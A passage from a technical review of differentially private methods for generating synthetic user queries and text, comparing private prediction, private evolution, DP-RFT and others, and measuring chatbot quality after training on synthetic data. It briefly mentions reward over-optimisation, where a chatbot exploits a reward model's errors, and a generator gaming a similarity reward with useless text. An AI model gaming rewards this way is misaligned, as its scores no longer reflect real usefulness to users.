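Three approaches avoid training on the real queries. In private prediction, a language model reads real queries in its prompt, and DP applies to each token it writes. In private evolution, the model writes drafts without reading any real query, and noisy votes determine which drafts are closest to the real ones. DP-RFT also compares drafts with real queries, but it uses the noisy results as a reward for training the generator.

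### Private prediction

A company could show a language model one real query and ask for something similar, but the answer might repeat the user's secret. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, instead run about 250 such prompts in parallel, each with a different real query, and combine their predictions for every token:

1. For each prompt, compute the model's score for every token in its vocabulary.
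2. Shift each prompt's scores so that the highest is 10, and raise any score below −10 to −10.
3. Average the scores over the 250 prompts.
4. Divide the averages by a temperature of 2, and draw one token with a probability proportional to the exponential of its result.
5. Append this token to all 250 prompts, and repeat until the text ends.

Step 4 is how language models normally choose tokens, and it is also a standard DP technique called the exponential mechanism, which picks an option at random but favours those with high scores. It protects privacy as long as no single record can change a score by much. Here, one query can shift an average by at most 10/250 = 0.04, which changes the probability of any token by at most about 4%, so this step needs no added noise. An earlier method by Tang and colleagues added noise to the probabilities of all tokens, although only one token appears in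 the text. Amin and colleagues calculate that, for a comparable guarantee, that noise would need a standard deviation of at least 0.2, on probabilities between 0 and 1.

The generator reads the real queries in full, so it has to run on machines the company trusts with them. It must also return scores for the whole vocabulary. Amin and colleagues could no longer reproduce the earlier results, partly because OpenAI had cut the number of top scores it returned per token from 100 to five. In practice, private prediction therefore needs a model with open weights or the cooperation of the model's owner.

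### Why the cost grows with the amount of text

Every token is computed from the same 250 queries, so the privacy losses add up. With the settings above and δ = 10⁻⁶, the paper's formula gives ε ≈ 1.1 for 100 tokens, 3.5 for 1,000 and 12.5 for 10,000. A generator fine-tuned with DP can produce any number of tokens without further privacy loss.

A company can generate more text by using more batches. Each real query belongs to only one batch, so using them all causes no more privacy loss than using one. This holds only if a query's batch depends on that query alone, for instance on a hash of its text. If the program filled the batches in order, removing one query would move later queries into different batches and change many outputs.

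The 180,000 real queries that Yu and colleagues used would fill 720 batches. At ε ≈ 3.5, these batches could produce 720,000 tokens, or about 14,000 synthetic queries of 50 tokens each. Yu and colleagues' fine-tuned generator produced a million synthetic queries.

Amin and colleagues generate more text from the same privacy budget by adding a public prompt, which contains no real query. Before drawing each token, the program measures how far the public prompt's prediction is from the average prediction of the 250 private prompts, and adds noise to the result. If the noisy distance is small, it draws the token from the public prompt's prediction. These tokens use none of the privacy budget, because the program compares predictions with a DP method called the sparse vector technique, which uses budget only when a comparison reveals a large difference.

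The public prompt helps most with text that has a fixed format. In a test with film records at ε = 1, the method produced 94 records without the public prompt, 80.6% of them well formed, and 893 with it, 95.5% of them well formed. Brackets and field names are easy to predict without private data, and as few as 20% of the tokens had to come from the private prompts.

Private prediction can produce enough text to train a classifier. Amin and colleagues generated between 2,500 and 200,000 reviews or news articles, depending on the dataset and ε. Classifiers trained on this text did about as well as those Kurakin and colleagues trained on text from a fully fine-tuned DP generator, but worse than those trained on text from the best fine-tuning method. Part of that gap may be due to generator size, since Amin and colleagues used a model with 2 billion weights and Kurakin and colleagues used one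 with 8 billion.

Private prediction works better than DP fine-tuning when there is little data. In *Generating synthetic data with differentially private LLM inference*, Bie and Syed (2025) tested both methods on about 1,000 news articles. They put 16 synthetic articles in a prompt and asked GPT-3 to classify real ones. GPT-3 was right 80.1% of the time when the examples came from private prediction, compared with 68.1% when they came from DP fine-tuning at the same privacy level. Fine-tuning has to protect everything the model could generate, so with few records all of its output is poor. Private prediction can produce a small number of good examples from a small dataset, the first within minutes.

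User queries are also harder to group than the texts in the classification tests, where every batch contained texts with the same label, such as sports news. Chatbot queries have no labels, and the average prediction from a request for a poem, a tax question and a Python error is unlikely to resemble any of them. A company could group its queries by topics taken from public text, as CTCL does, and each query's batch would still depend only on that query.

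### InvisibleInk

Running 250 prompts for every token takes a lot of compute. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) reduced the number of prompts by about a factor of eight. Most of a token's score reflects grammar and general knowledge, which the model has even without a real text in its prompt. Amin and colleagues clip the whole score, so they also use privacy budget on this general knowledge.

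InvisibleInk clips only the difference between a word's scores under the private and public prompts. Suppose the model gives the word "admitted" a score of 14 with the public prompt and 14.6 with a prompt containing a real hospital note. Only the 0.6 counts as private. The program clips these differences, averages them over the batch and adds the average to the public score. In a test on hospital notes, more than 95% of the differences were between −1 and 1, whereas clipping the full scores required a limit of about 8. With a limit one-eighth as high, a batch one-eighth as large gives the same guarantee.

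The second improvement keeps out unlikely tokens. Text generators often draw only from the 100 or so most likely tokens, because the others, taken together, come up often enough to spoil a long text. Choosing these 100 from the private scores would break DP, because removing one real text could push a token off the list. That token's probability would then drop from a positive number to zero, which no finite ε allows. InvisibleInk therefore selects the list using the public scores alone and extends it by a small margin to include any token that a single real text could have lifted into the top 100. The margin adds only about ten tokens.

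Vinod and colleagues generated 1,000 synthetic discharge summaries with a model of 1.1 billion weights and compared them with real ones using MAUVE.

| Method | Real texts per batch | MAUVE, ε = 1 | MAUVE, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvisibleInk | 7 | 0.669 | 0.720 |
| InvisibleInk | 31 | 0.692 | 0.750 |
| Amin and colleagues | 127 | no text | 0.701 |

The same model scored 0.686 when it wrote summaries without any of the patients' private notes. InvisibleInk barely improved on that score at ε = 1, and the gain was modest even at ε = 10. When the budget is too small, InvisibleInk still produces fluent text by falling back on the public model's predictions, so fluency doesn't show that the real texts had any influence. The older method's failure is obvious because it runs out of budget before writing anything.

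### A few examples for a prompt

Some uses need only a handful of synthetic texts. A few-shot prompt contains several worked examples, such as queries labeled with their correct categories, followed by the case the model should decide. If the examples are real queries, any answer could reveal part of them, so the company would have to account for the privacy loss from every answer. Examples written under DP need no such accounting, because post-processing DP output causes no further privacy loss.

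Four synthetic examples use little of the privacy budget. If each has 50 tokens and comes from its own batch of 250, the formula gives a total of ε ≈ 0.75. Amin and colleagues tested such prompts with a small version of GPT-3 that sorted news into four categories. Its accuracy was 24.8% without examples, no better than guessing. With four synthetic examples at ε = 1, accuracy rose to 75.9%, about the same as with four real ones (75.3%).

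Increasing the number of synthetic examples from 4 to 64 raised accuracy by only about three points, to 78.7%, a difference that could be chance with 250 test articles. More examples helped much more on a task with 14 categories, where accuracy rose from 72.3% to 91.5% in a version of the test without DP.

### Private evolution

Private evolution keeps the real queries away from the language model altogether. Lin and colleagues developed it for images, and Xie and colleagues adapted it to text under the name Aug-PE. To produce 2,000 synthetic texts, it works roughly as follows:

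1. Ask a language model for 14,000 texts of the desired kind, with varied keywords in the prompts.
2. Compute an embedding for every candidate and for every real text.
3. For each real text, find the nearest candidate and give it one vote.
4. Add Gaussian noise to each candidate's votes.
5. Keep the 2,000 candidates with the most votes.
6. Ask the language model for six variations of each, either by rephrasing it or by filling in words that the program has blanked out.
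7. Return to step 2 with the 2,000 survivors and their 12,000 variations, and stop after about ten rounds.

Yu and colleagues use the same kind of vote to choose among finished queries. In Aug-PE, the vote also determines what the language model writes next. The model receives only its own earlier drafts, so the company can use an outside service such as GPT-3.5. An embedding model still has to process the real texts, but it is small enough for the company to run itself. The embeddings must also stay inside the company, because software can turn them back into readable text.

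Each real text adds one vote per round, and the privacy losses from all rounds add up. If 75,000 real texts vote on 14,000 candidates in each of ten rounds, a candidate receives about five votes per round on average. At ε = 1, the noise added to each candidate's count has a standard deviation of about 13 votes, so only candidates that attract many votes stand out.

Xie and colleagues tested Aug-PE on Yelp business reviews, peer reviews of machine-learning papers, and medical abstracts. When both methods used the same GPT-2 models as generators, Aug-PE roughly matched DP fine-tuning on the Yelp reviews but did worse on the abstracts. At ε = 1, a small model trained on Aug-PE's abstracts predicted 27.2% of the next words correctly, compared with 31.1% for one trained on text from DP fine-tuning. GPT-2 has little medical knowledge, and Aug-PE's votes can only select from text the generator can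 produce. With GPT-3.5 as the generator, the small model's accuracy was 32.4%.

Most of that last result came from GPT-3.5 rather than from the private data. Its first drafts, written before any vote, gave 31.9%, and all the rounds of voting without noise raised this to only 32.7%. The votes helped more in predicting a paper's research area from its review, where they raised accuracy from 34.4% to 45.4%. A company considering private evolution should therefore compare it with plain prompting, which uses no private data.

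Vinod and colleagues also found that Aug-PE's performance depends on the text its generator was trained on. Aug-PE did clearly worse than InvisibleInk on hospital notes, but in preliminary tests it was competitive on Yelp reviews, which resemble much of the text used to train language models.

Aug-PE took far less computing time than DP fine-tuning for short texts. Fine-tuning the largest GPT-2 model in the test on Yelp reviews took 1,764 hours on a single graphics processor, plus 7 hours to generate 100,000 reviews. Aug-PE took 139 hours with six variations of each surviving text and 27 hours with one.

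### DP-RFT

In private evolution, the generator never improves, so it has to search again in each round for text that gets votes. *DP-RFT* instead uses the comparisons with real text to update the generator's weights.

The generator, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, writes 128 texts at each step from prompts based on public knowledge of the subject. An embedding model measures each one's similarity to every real text. To calculate a text's reward, the program caps these similarities, adds them up, adds Gaussian noise and divides by the number of real texts. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the generator's weights to make texts with high rewards more likely. Only the noisy rewards leave the protected environment, so training can take place outside it.

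A generator rewarded only for similarity can raise its score with text that the embedding model rates highly but that is useless for training. GPT-4o therefore checks whether each text does what its prompt asked for, and the reward drops to zero if it does not. Removing this check in a test on medical abstracts raised similarity, but a GPT-2 model trained on the resulting text predicted 36.9% of the tokens correctly, compared with 38.3% with the check.

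They also tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. They treated 10,000 conversations as private and trained the generator for 200 steps. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on 2,000 synthetic conversations and measured how often it correctly predicted the next token in unseen real conversations. For comparison, they used DP to train GPT-2 directly on 2,000 real conversations.

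| What GPT-2 trained on | No DP | ε = 4 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 51.00% | 47.95% | 47.06% |
| Synthetic, DP-RFT | 45.27% | 45.42% | 45.03% |
| Synthetic, Aug-PE | 42.39% | 43.61% | 43.46% |
| Synthetic, unadapted Qwen | 33.00% | 33.00% | 33.00% |

At ε = 4, DP-RFT closed 83% of the gap between text from the unadapted model and text from a model trained directly on real conversations, and Aug-PE closed 71%. So a generator can learn a good deal about what these conversations look like without access to the real text.

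The privacy budget hardly affected DP-RFT. At ε = 1, the noise on a single reward is about 0.05, which is larger than the rise in average similarity over the whole training run (from 0.27 to 0.30). But the algorithm learns from more than 25,000 rewards, so much of the noise averages out.

The table probably understates the advantage of training on real conversations, because the direct training used only 2,000 of the 10,000. In a parallel test with BERT-Small, a much smaller model, using all 10,000 raised accuracy at ε = 4 from 8.3% to 13.9%. DP-RFT and Aug-PE both reached about 14% in that test, so all three methods performed almost equally.

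Next-token accuracy does not measure how well a chatbot answers. It is also a weak test of the queries, because it covers whole conversations, in which ChatGPT's replies are much longer than the user's messages. Synthetic conversations can therefore score well by matching ChatGPT's style. The result does not measure variety either. DP-RFT's conversations were closer to the real ones on average, but Aug-PE's matched the overall distribution better on a standard measure of distance between embeddings.

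The privacy proof also has a small gap. It assumes that no similarity score is above the cap or below its negative, but the published procedure limits only high scores. This hardly matters for ordinary similarities, which are rarely strongly negative. For conversations, however, the reward also includes terms for word overlap and message length, and the proof does not cover their range.

For long texts, DP-RFT needed less computation than Aug-PE, a private evolution method. DP-RFT took 40 GPU-hours to train and one more to write 2,000 conversations. Aug-PE took about 100 GPU-hours to write the same number because it rewrote long conversations in each of its ten rounds.

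### Private seeds

*Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026) rewrites real texts one by one. Software first masks phone numbers and similar patterns, and a summarising model then writes five short versions of each text. The program scores each version by its similarity to the original, adds noise to the scores and keeps the version with the highest noisy score. A language model expands this version into a full text and rephrases it. Filters then discard results that are still too close to the original.

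The method's DP proof covers only the choice among the five versions. All five summarise the same user's real text, so choosing privately among them does not hide what they have in common. If all five mention a rare illness, the synthetic text probably will too, and that mention would not have appeared without the user's text. The release as a whole therefore has no DP guarantee.

The noise also has little effect on quality, because it makes the choice almost random. At ε = 1 its standard deviation is 4.8, while the similarity scores lie between 0 and 1. In a test on Reddit posts about financial hardship, with GPT-2 as the generator, a model trained on the synthetic text predicted 35.5% of next words correctly at both ε = 4 and ε = 1. Training on text from a GPT-2 fine-tuned with DP gave about 5%, but that method protects the entire release, so the comparison is unfair.

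In most of Ma and Rajtmajer's tests, membership inference did little better than chance. They acknowledge that they did not test attackers who combine many synthetic texts to build a profile of one person.

### Synthesis without a trusted collector

All the methods so far assume that a company already holds the queries. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) leaves them on the users' devices. Each device computes an embedding of its user's text and finds which cell of a public grid contains it, so texts with similar meanings usually share a cell. One server converts the cell's number into a code without learning the number or the code. A random sample of devices then send their codes to a second server, which counts the codes for each cell and drops any cell with too few.

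Devices in the remaining cells then add noise to their embeddings and split each into two shares, one for each server. A single share reveals nothing. The servers combine their totals to get a noisy average for each cell, and software turns this average back into text. A language model can paraphrase that text to produce more examples.

Only the user handles the original text, provided that the two servers do not collude and everyone follows the protocol. Users take part in at most two short exchanges, whereas private evolution on users' devices would require sending thousands of candidates to every device in every round.

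A DP release may contain a text that closely resembles one user's unusual message, by coincidence or because the generator could already produce something similar. Dropping the small cells also addresses this problem. Bao and colleagues prove that their noisy averages are unlikely to fall near any text with few neighbours. As a result, rare concerns disappear from the synthetic data by design. On four datasets, the quality was comparable to that of a leading method that collects all texts in one place, although the experiments simulated the noise and each user contributed only one text.

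### Guided diffusion

In *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation*, Pang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also generate text from noisy averages of embeddings, but they assume one organisation holds the data. A DP clustering program groups the real texts by meaning and releases a noisy centre for each group. A diffusion language model then writes texts whose embeddings are close to these centres.

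Such a model starts with a block of blanks and fills them all in, rather than writing from left to right. It then blanks out the weakest tokens and fills them in again. At each step, the method of Pang and colleagues draws several versions of the whole block and keeps the one closest to the target. It then blanks out the tokens that contribute least to the match and those the model was least sure of.

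On medical abstracts at ε = 1, a small model trained on 2,000 of these texts predicted 32.7% of next words correctly. Using the same diffusion model to generate text, private evolution reached 22.2% and DP fine-tuning reached 25.5%. But requiring all methods to use a diffusion model puts private evolution at a disadvantage. Xie and colleagues had already reached 32.4% on essentially the same test using private evolution with GPT-3.5.

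Pang and colleagues also describe their result as close to 34.6%, which they give as the upper limit for real abstracts without DP. But Xie and colleagues report 34.6% for only 2,000 real abstracts, and 47.6% for all 75,316.

Another test used peer reviews from 2026, which appeared after the release of all the models involved. Guided diffusion beat DP fine-tuning with one diffusion model and roughly matched it with another. It clearly beat private evolution with both. The researchers did not test guided diffusion on chatbot queries.

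### How the methods compare

The computing times in the table come from different tests and hardware, so they show only rough differences.

| Method | What processes the real text | Computation | Volume of text | Fidelity to the real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP fine-tuning | The generator, in training | High; 1,764 GPU-hours for GPT-2 on Yelp reviews | Unlimited | Usually best with plenty of data and a large generator |
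| Private prediction | The generator, in its prompt | No training; from about 8 to over 250 model runs per token | Limited by ε and the number of real texts | Good with little data, below the best fine-tuning at scale |
| Private evolution | An embedding model | No training; 27 to 139 GPU-hours for 100,000 Yelp reviews, about 100 for 2,000 long conversations | Limited by how thinly the votes spread | Depends on what the generator already knows |
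| DP-RFT | An embedding model | 40 GPU-hours of training for conversations | Unlimited | Above private evolution, below direct DP training of GPT-2 on real conversations |
| Private seeds | A summarising model and the final filters | Somewhat less than private evolution | At most about one per real text used | Close to individual originals, but without DP for the release |
| Distributed synthesis | Each user's own device | Light for users; two servers | One text per common group, plus paraphrases | Comparable to a leading centralised method, but without rare subjects |
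| Guided diffusion | An embedding model and a clustering program | 22 GPU-hours for 2,000 peer reviews | Unlimited | Strong on abstracts and peer reviews, untested on queries |

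## How much worse are a chatbot's answers after training on synthetic queries?

MAUVE scores and next-word accuracy measure how closely synthetic text resembles real text, but not how well a chatbot trained on it answers. Yu and colleagues tested this by training a chatbot on synthetic queries instead of real ones. Its answers were a little worse with synthetic queries at ε = 5.98, and somewhat worse still at ε = 2.91.

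### The supervised experiment

The researchers compared their 180,000 real queries with synthetic sets of the same size and with 180,000 queries from FLAN, a public collection based on classic language-processing tasks. To save time and money, they used GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of human annotators to answer every query, at about $80 per 100,000 answers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of LLaMA 7B, which has 7 billion weights, on each set of queries and answers.

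The test used 800 real queries held back from training. For each query, GPT-4 picked the better of two answers, one from the model under test and one from the FLAN-trained model. The FLAN-trained model is the baseline, so its win rate is 50% by definition.

| What the 7B chatbot trained on | Win rate | Points below real queries | Share of the gain over FLAN kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real queries, no DP | 68.9% | 0 | 100% |
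| 300,000 synthetic queries, ε = 5.98 | 68.1% | 0.8 | 96% |
| Synthetic queries, ε = 5.98 | 67.8% | 1.1 | 94% |
| Synthetic queries, ε = 2.91 | 65.6% | 3.3 | 83% |
| Synthetic queries, ε = 5.94, no resampling | 62.7% | 6.2 | 67% |
| Real queries and answers, trained with DP, ε = 5.94 | 60.7% | 8.2 | 57% |
| FLAN queries, no DP | 50% | 18.9 | 0% |

A loss of 1.1 points means the chatbot wins about nine fewer of the 800 comparisons. The last column compares the loss with the gain from training on real queries instead of FLAN. Training on real queries raised the win rate by 18.9 points over FLAN, and training on the synthetic queries at ε = 5.98 raised it by 17.8 points.

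These shares depend heavily on the baseline. FLAN resembles real queries poorly, so almost any set of user-like queries would beat it. Yu and colleagues also tested Vicuna, a public chatbot trained from LLaMA on conversations that people chose to share online. Vicuna 7B won 64.1% of its comparisons. Real queries add only 4.8 points to that result. Synthetic queries keep 77% of this gain at ε = 5.98 and 31% at ε = 2.91. The comparison is rough because Vicuna's training differed in more than its queries. But a company with access to good public conversations gains less from its own users' queries, and a strict privacy budget can remove much of that gain.

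Resampling the synthetic queries to match the real queries' mix of subjects affects answer quality more than the privacy budget (ε) does. It raised the win rate by 5.1 points at almost the same ε, and resampled queries at ε = 2.91 did better than queries without resampling at ε = 5.94.

### How certain the small differences are

For the 7B models that Yu and colleagues trained, the win rates varied by only 0.3 to 0.4 points across three random seeds. That variation is too small to include the sampling error from the choice of test queries. With 800 queries, sampling alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.6 points. If all the models answered the same queries, some of this error cancels out when they are compared, but a difference of 1.1 points could still be due to chance.

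The researchers also compared models trained on synthetic queries directly with the one trained on real queries. The model trained at ε = 5.98 won 48.0% of these comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. Without resampling, the figure was 44.2%. Only the second result differs from 50% by more than chance would explain.

They did not report this comparison for ε = 2.91, but it can be estimated from the first table using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors. The model gives each competitor a fixed strength and sets the odds of a win equal to the ratio of the two strengths. It predicts a win rate of about 46% for ε = 2.91. For ε = 5.98, it predicts 48.7%, close to the measured 48.0%.

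### A larger chatbot and more queries

The researchers repeated the experiment with a chatbot of 13 billion weights, tested against the same 7B baseline. It reached 74.0% with synthetic queries at ε = 5.98, 73.2% at ε = 2.91 and 71.5% without resampling. The stricter privacy budget lowered the score by 0.8 points, compared with 2.2 for the smaller chatbot, and resampling helped half as much as it did for the smaller one. The researchers did not train a 13B chatbot on the real queries, so the loss from replacing them is unknown at this size.

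A DP generator can write more queries with no further privacy loss, so Yu and colleagues also tried 300,000 instead of 180,000. The win rate rose by 0.3 points for the 7B chatbot and 0.5 for the 13B one, and from 48.0% to 49.1% in the direct comparison with the model trained on real queries. All three results improved, but each gain is small enough to be chance. Generating the 120,000 extra answers with GPT-3.5-Turbo cost less than $100. Human annotators would charge far more, and a company that pays them would probably get better value from improving the answers it already has.

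The paper's introduction attributes an 8.6% relative improvement to resampling. That figure matches the rise from 62.7% to 68.1%, which includes the benefit of the extra queries. When both sets contain 180,000 queries, the relative improvement is 8.1%.

### Why DP training on the real pairs did worse

A company could instead let annotators answer the real queries and then train the chatbot on the results with DP. At ε = 5.94, this gave a win rate of 60.7%, two points lower than training on synthetic queries without resampling. It also protects users less, because annotators still read their real queries.

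Yu and colleagues suspect that the answers are the problem. An answer can repeat private details from a real query, for instance when a user asks for a letter to a named person, so DP training has to protect the answer too. Answers are typically much longer than queries, so clipping removes more of what the chatbot could learn from them.

Only the generator of the synthetic queries is trained with DP. GPT-3.5-Turbo answers these queries without added noise, and the chatbot trains on the answers in the ordinary way. Even a clumsy query can get a good answer for the chatbot to learn from.

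The researchers did not test this explanation separately. They had also chosen their DP settings by how well a generator's queries matched the real ones, and they describe no separate search for settings suited to training on pairs, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

How much direct DP training reduces answer quality also varies by model. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) trained newer models on about 14,000 human comparisons of answers. At ε = 4, DP lowered Llama-3-8B's win rate from 59.1% to 45.8%, but Qwen-3-4B's only from 59.4% to 54.9%.

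When a model has to learn facts from the private text, training on that text directly with DP can work slightly better than training on synthetic text. Liu and colleagues found this in their benchmark of invented creatures and recent news, although both approaches did badly.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes its own answers, and a second model, the reward model, scores them. The training set needs queries but no answers, so this experiment removes GPT-3.5-Turbo's influence.

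Yu and colleagues used Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-weight model, because this kind of training is slow with larger models. They started from a version that others had fine-tuned on public data. They trained separate copies on real queries, FLAN queries, synthetic queries made without DP, and synthetic queries made with DP, with and without resampling. Each copy processed about 300,000 queries. During training, they tested each copy on 800 real queries, measuring its average reward and its win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo.

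The results appear as curves rather than a table. The curves for DP synthetic queries stayed close to those for real queries, and FLAN did worse on both measures. Late in training, rewards kept rising while win rates fell, for both real and synthetic queries. This is reward over-optimisation, a known problem in which a chatbot learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

The experiment skipped the step that exposes users' queries to annotators, who compare several answers to each query. To save money, the researchers used an existing reward model trained on public preference data. Nobody compared answers to synthetic queries, so the results don't show whether such comparisons would teach a reward model what real users prefer. Training on real queries was also at a slight disadvantage, because there were only 180,000 of them and the chatbot had to reuse some, while the synthetic sets were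 large enough to avoid this.

### Queries from other sources

In the paper's appendix, Yu and colleagues also report a test on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 queries from public test sets. They compared answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. GPT-3 wrote some of the queries, and Yu and colleagues warn that the benchmark does not represent what real users ask.

| What the chatbot trained on | 7B win rate | 13B win rate |
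|---|---|---|
| Real queries, no DP | 74.2% | not tested |
| Synthetic queries, ε = 5.98 | 71.6% | not tested |
| 300,000 synthetic queries, ε = 5.98 | 71.2% | 80.6% |
| Synthetic queries, ε = 5.94, no resampling | 70.2% | not tested |
| Real queries and answers, trained with DP, ε = 5.94 | 64.9% | not tested |
| FLAN queries, no DP | 63.9% | not tested |
| Vicuna | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| LLaMA2-Chat, Meta's own chatbot | 71.4% | 81.1% |

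The loss is larger here than on the Chatbot Arena queries. The 7B chatbot scored 2.6 points lower when trained on synthetic queries at ε = 5.98 and kept about three quarters of the gain over FLAN, while DP training on the real pairs kept only a tenth of that gain.

On AlpacaEval, resampling added 1.4 points, compared with 5.1 in the main test. Resampling adjusts the mix of subjects to match what Chatbot Arena users asked, and that mix is less useful for a benchmark drawn from other sources. Similarly, Vicuna lost to the chatbot trained on synthetic queries at either privacy budget when tested on Chatbot Arena queries, but it won on AlpacaEval. Part of the synthetic queries' advantage in the main test therefore came from resembling the test queries. A company serving its own users wants that resemblance, but it shouldn't expect the same benefit on other kinds of request.

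### A language model as judge

Yu and colleagues cite research that found GPT-4 about as effective as people at this kind of evaluation. But language models have biases as judges, including one that affects how they rate models trained on another model's answers.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5, and had both teachers compare the two students. Each teacher favoured its own student, giving it a win rate that was on average 23.6% higher, in relative terms, than the mean of the two teachers' win rates for that student. The bias fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and to 2.8% for models from an older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Subjective tasks such as writing showed more bias than mathematics.

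The chatbot experiment used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the teacher and GPT-4 as the judge, which is closest to the 2.8% case. All the training sets had the same teacher, so any such bias should largely cancel out in comparisons among real, synthetic and FLAN queries. It may not cancel out in comparisons with LLaMA2-Chat, which Meta trained differently.

Answer length is harder to rule out. Li and colleagues note that AlpacaEval's second version greatly reduced the effect of length on its results. Yu and colleagues used the first version's prompt and mention no correction for length. Many classic language tasks have short answers, so the FLAN-trained baseline may have learned to answer briefly and lost some comparisons for that reason. Part of the 18.9-point gain would then reflect length rather than quality, which would affect the shares in the first table more than the gap between real and synthetic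 queries.

### A stronger model as teacher

GPT-3.5-Turbo was also a much better chatbot than LLaMA 7B. A smaller model trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers can learn how to structure an explanation or write working code, even if the queries have lost much of their original detail.

The benchmark from Liu and colleagues rules out this kind of help. In the test with invented creatures, a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights answered 92.5% of the questions correctly after training on synthetic text made without DP. After training on text made with DP at ε = 10, it answered 3.86% correctly. The MAUVE score fell only from 0.83 to 0.73, so the text still looked much like the original even though it had lost almost all the facts.

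This is consistent with the chatbot results, because a company's annotators know things that the queries do not contain. If a synthetic query asks how to sort a list in Python, the annotator can supply the answer. The high win rates therefore apply when the queries show what users want and someone else provides the knowledge.

Gao and Yang show how much the writer of the answers can matter. Their private data consists of comparisons, each with a query, the answer that a person preferred and the answer that the person rejected. The method learns these preferences with DP and applies them to public queries:

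1. Represent each private comparison by the difference between the embeddings of its two answers, each taken together with the query.
2. Compress these differences to 20 numbers and group them into five clusters, both with DP.
3. Train a small scoring model with DP for each cluster.
4. Have a language model write five answers to each public query.
5. Pick one of the scoring models at random, in proportion to cluster size, and keep the answers it scores highest and lowest.

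The chatbot first learns to imitate the high-scoring answers and then trains on the pairs. GPT-4o compares the chatbot's answers with ones that people preferred in the test data. The table shows win rates on OpenAssistant, a public dataset of assistant conversations, with ε = 4 for the synthetic comparisons.

| Chatbot | Before training | Real comparisons, no DP | Synthetic, answers by Qwen-3-4B | Synthetic, answers by Llama-3-8B |
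|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 48.2% | 59.4% | 86.5% | 51.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.3% | 33.9% | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.2% | 59.1% | 60.3% | 42.3% |

Switching the model that wrote the answers changed the win rate by 35 points for one chatbot and 18 for another, while removing DP from the method raised it by less than two points in every case. With the better answer-writing model, training on synthetic comparisons even beat training on real ones without DP, a result that reflects the quality of the answers more than the effect of privacy. Gao and Yang report that their method still beat direct DP training when both used the same queries or the same answer-writing model, so the method itself also helps.

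All their queries were public, so their results do not measure how much worse a chatbot's answers are after training on synthetic queries. But they show why it was important that Yu and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer both the real and the synthetic queries. If people had answered the real ones, the win rates would mostly have reflected the difference between human answers and GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

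### Losses that an average can hide

A small average loss can be spread evenly or concentrated in a few requests. If the chatbot trained on synthetic queries at ε = 5.98 lost every comparison on one type of request and matched the chatbot trained on real queries on the rest, that type would need to make up only 1.6% of the test, or about 13 queries, to produce the whole 1.1-point loss. At ε = 2.91, about 38 queries would be enough. An uneven loss is plausible because DP noise distorts rare subjects most, but Yu and colleagues do not report win rates by subject.

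Data cleaning could affect the result in either direction. The researchers removed duplicates before they set aside the test queries, so a question that a thousand people asked counts the same as one that a single person asked. Common requests are the easiest to preserve under DP, so a test that weighted queries by how often people typed them might show a smaller average loss. On the other hand, the researchers removed about 20% of the conversations because they were not in English. Languages with few users are probably harder to preserve, as other rare subjects are, and the win rates don't cover them.

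### Newer models, longer chats and whole users

No later study seems to have repeated this comparison with newer chatbots, multi-turn conversations or user-level privacy. Tan and colleagues used a more recent method on chatbot queries, but they measured how well very small models predicted the next word.

Better models could change the result in either direction. A stronger generator should write better synthetic queries, as the 13B model did than the 7B model. But a chatbot that already answers well has less to learn from users. In Gao and Yang's tests, training on real comparisons without DP added 43 points for Llama-3-8B and only 11 for Qwen-3-4B, which started much higher. A loss of three points would matter more for Qwen-3-4B because it would be a larger share of the gain.

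Repeating the experiment would also require new data, because LMSYS-Chat-1M has been public since 2023 and newer models may have been pretrained on the queries treated as private. *SynBench* (2025) tested this kind of contamination with the open model OLMo-2. Classifiers trained on the synthetic text improved by up to 3.4% as more of the private samples leaked into pretraining. An effect that large could hide the entire loss that Yu and colleagues measured at ε = 5.98.

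The experiment used only the first message of each conversation. Later messages, such as a request to make the answer shorter, often make sense only in context, so to include them the generator would have to write whole conversations. If DP training on answers reduced quality so much because answers are long, whole conversations will probably also lose more quality than single queries, since they are longer.

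User-level privacy, which protects all of a person's queries together, would be even harder to achieve. With ε = 5.98 per query, the effective ε for a person who typed ten queries can approach 60. Bao and colleagues aim for user-level protection but assume that each user holds a single text. In the 7B experiment, 37% more noise in fine-tuning lowered the win rate by 2.2 points. Protecting heavy users could require far more noise, and no win rates have been published for that case.

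## What do synthetic queries cost a search system?

Search companies needed private substitutes for real queries long before ChatGPT appeared. In August 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches made by more than 650,000 people over three months. It intended the file for researchers and had replaced every user name with a number. AOL withdrew the file within days, but others had already copied it.

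Each user number still linked all of one person's searches. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a nearby subdivision and several people named Arnold, according to the *New York Times* report quoted in Schneier on Security's *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006). These searches led a reporter to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow who had also looked up her friends' illnesses.

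### Publishing only the common queries

Three years later, Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2009), in *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately*, proposed a way to publish part of a search log under DP:

1. Keep only the first d queries of each user.
2. Count how often each query occurs, and add random noise to the count.
3. Publish the query if its noisy count is above a threshold K.
4. Publish a fresh noisy count for each of these queries, and noisy counts of the clicks on its top ten results.

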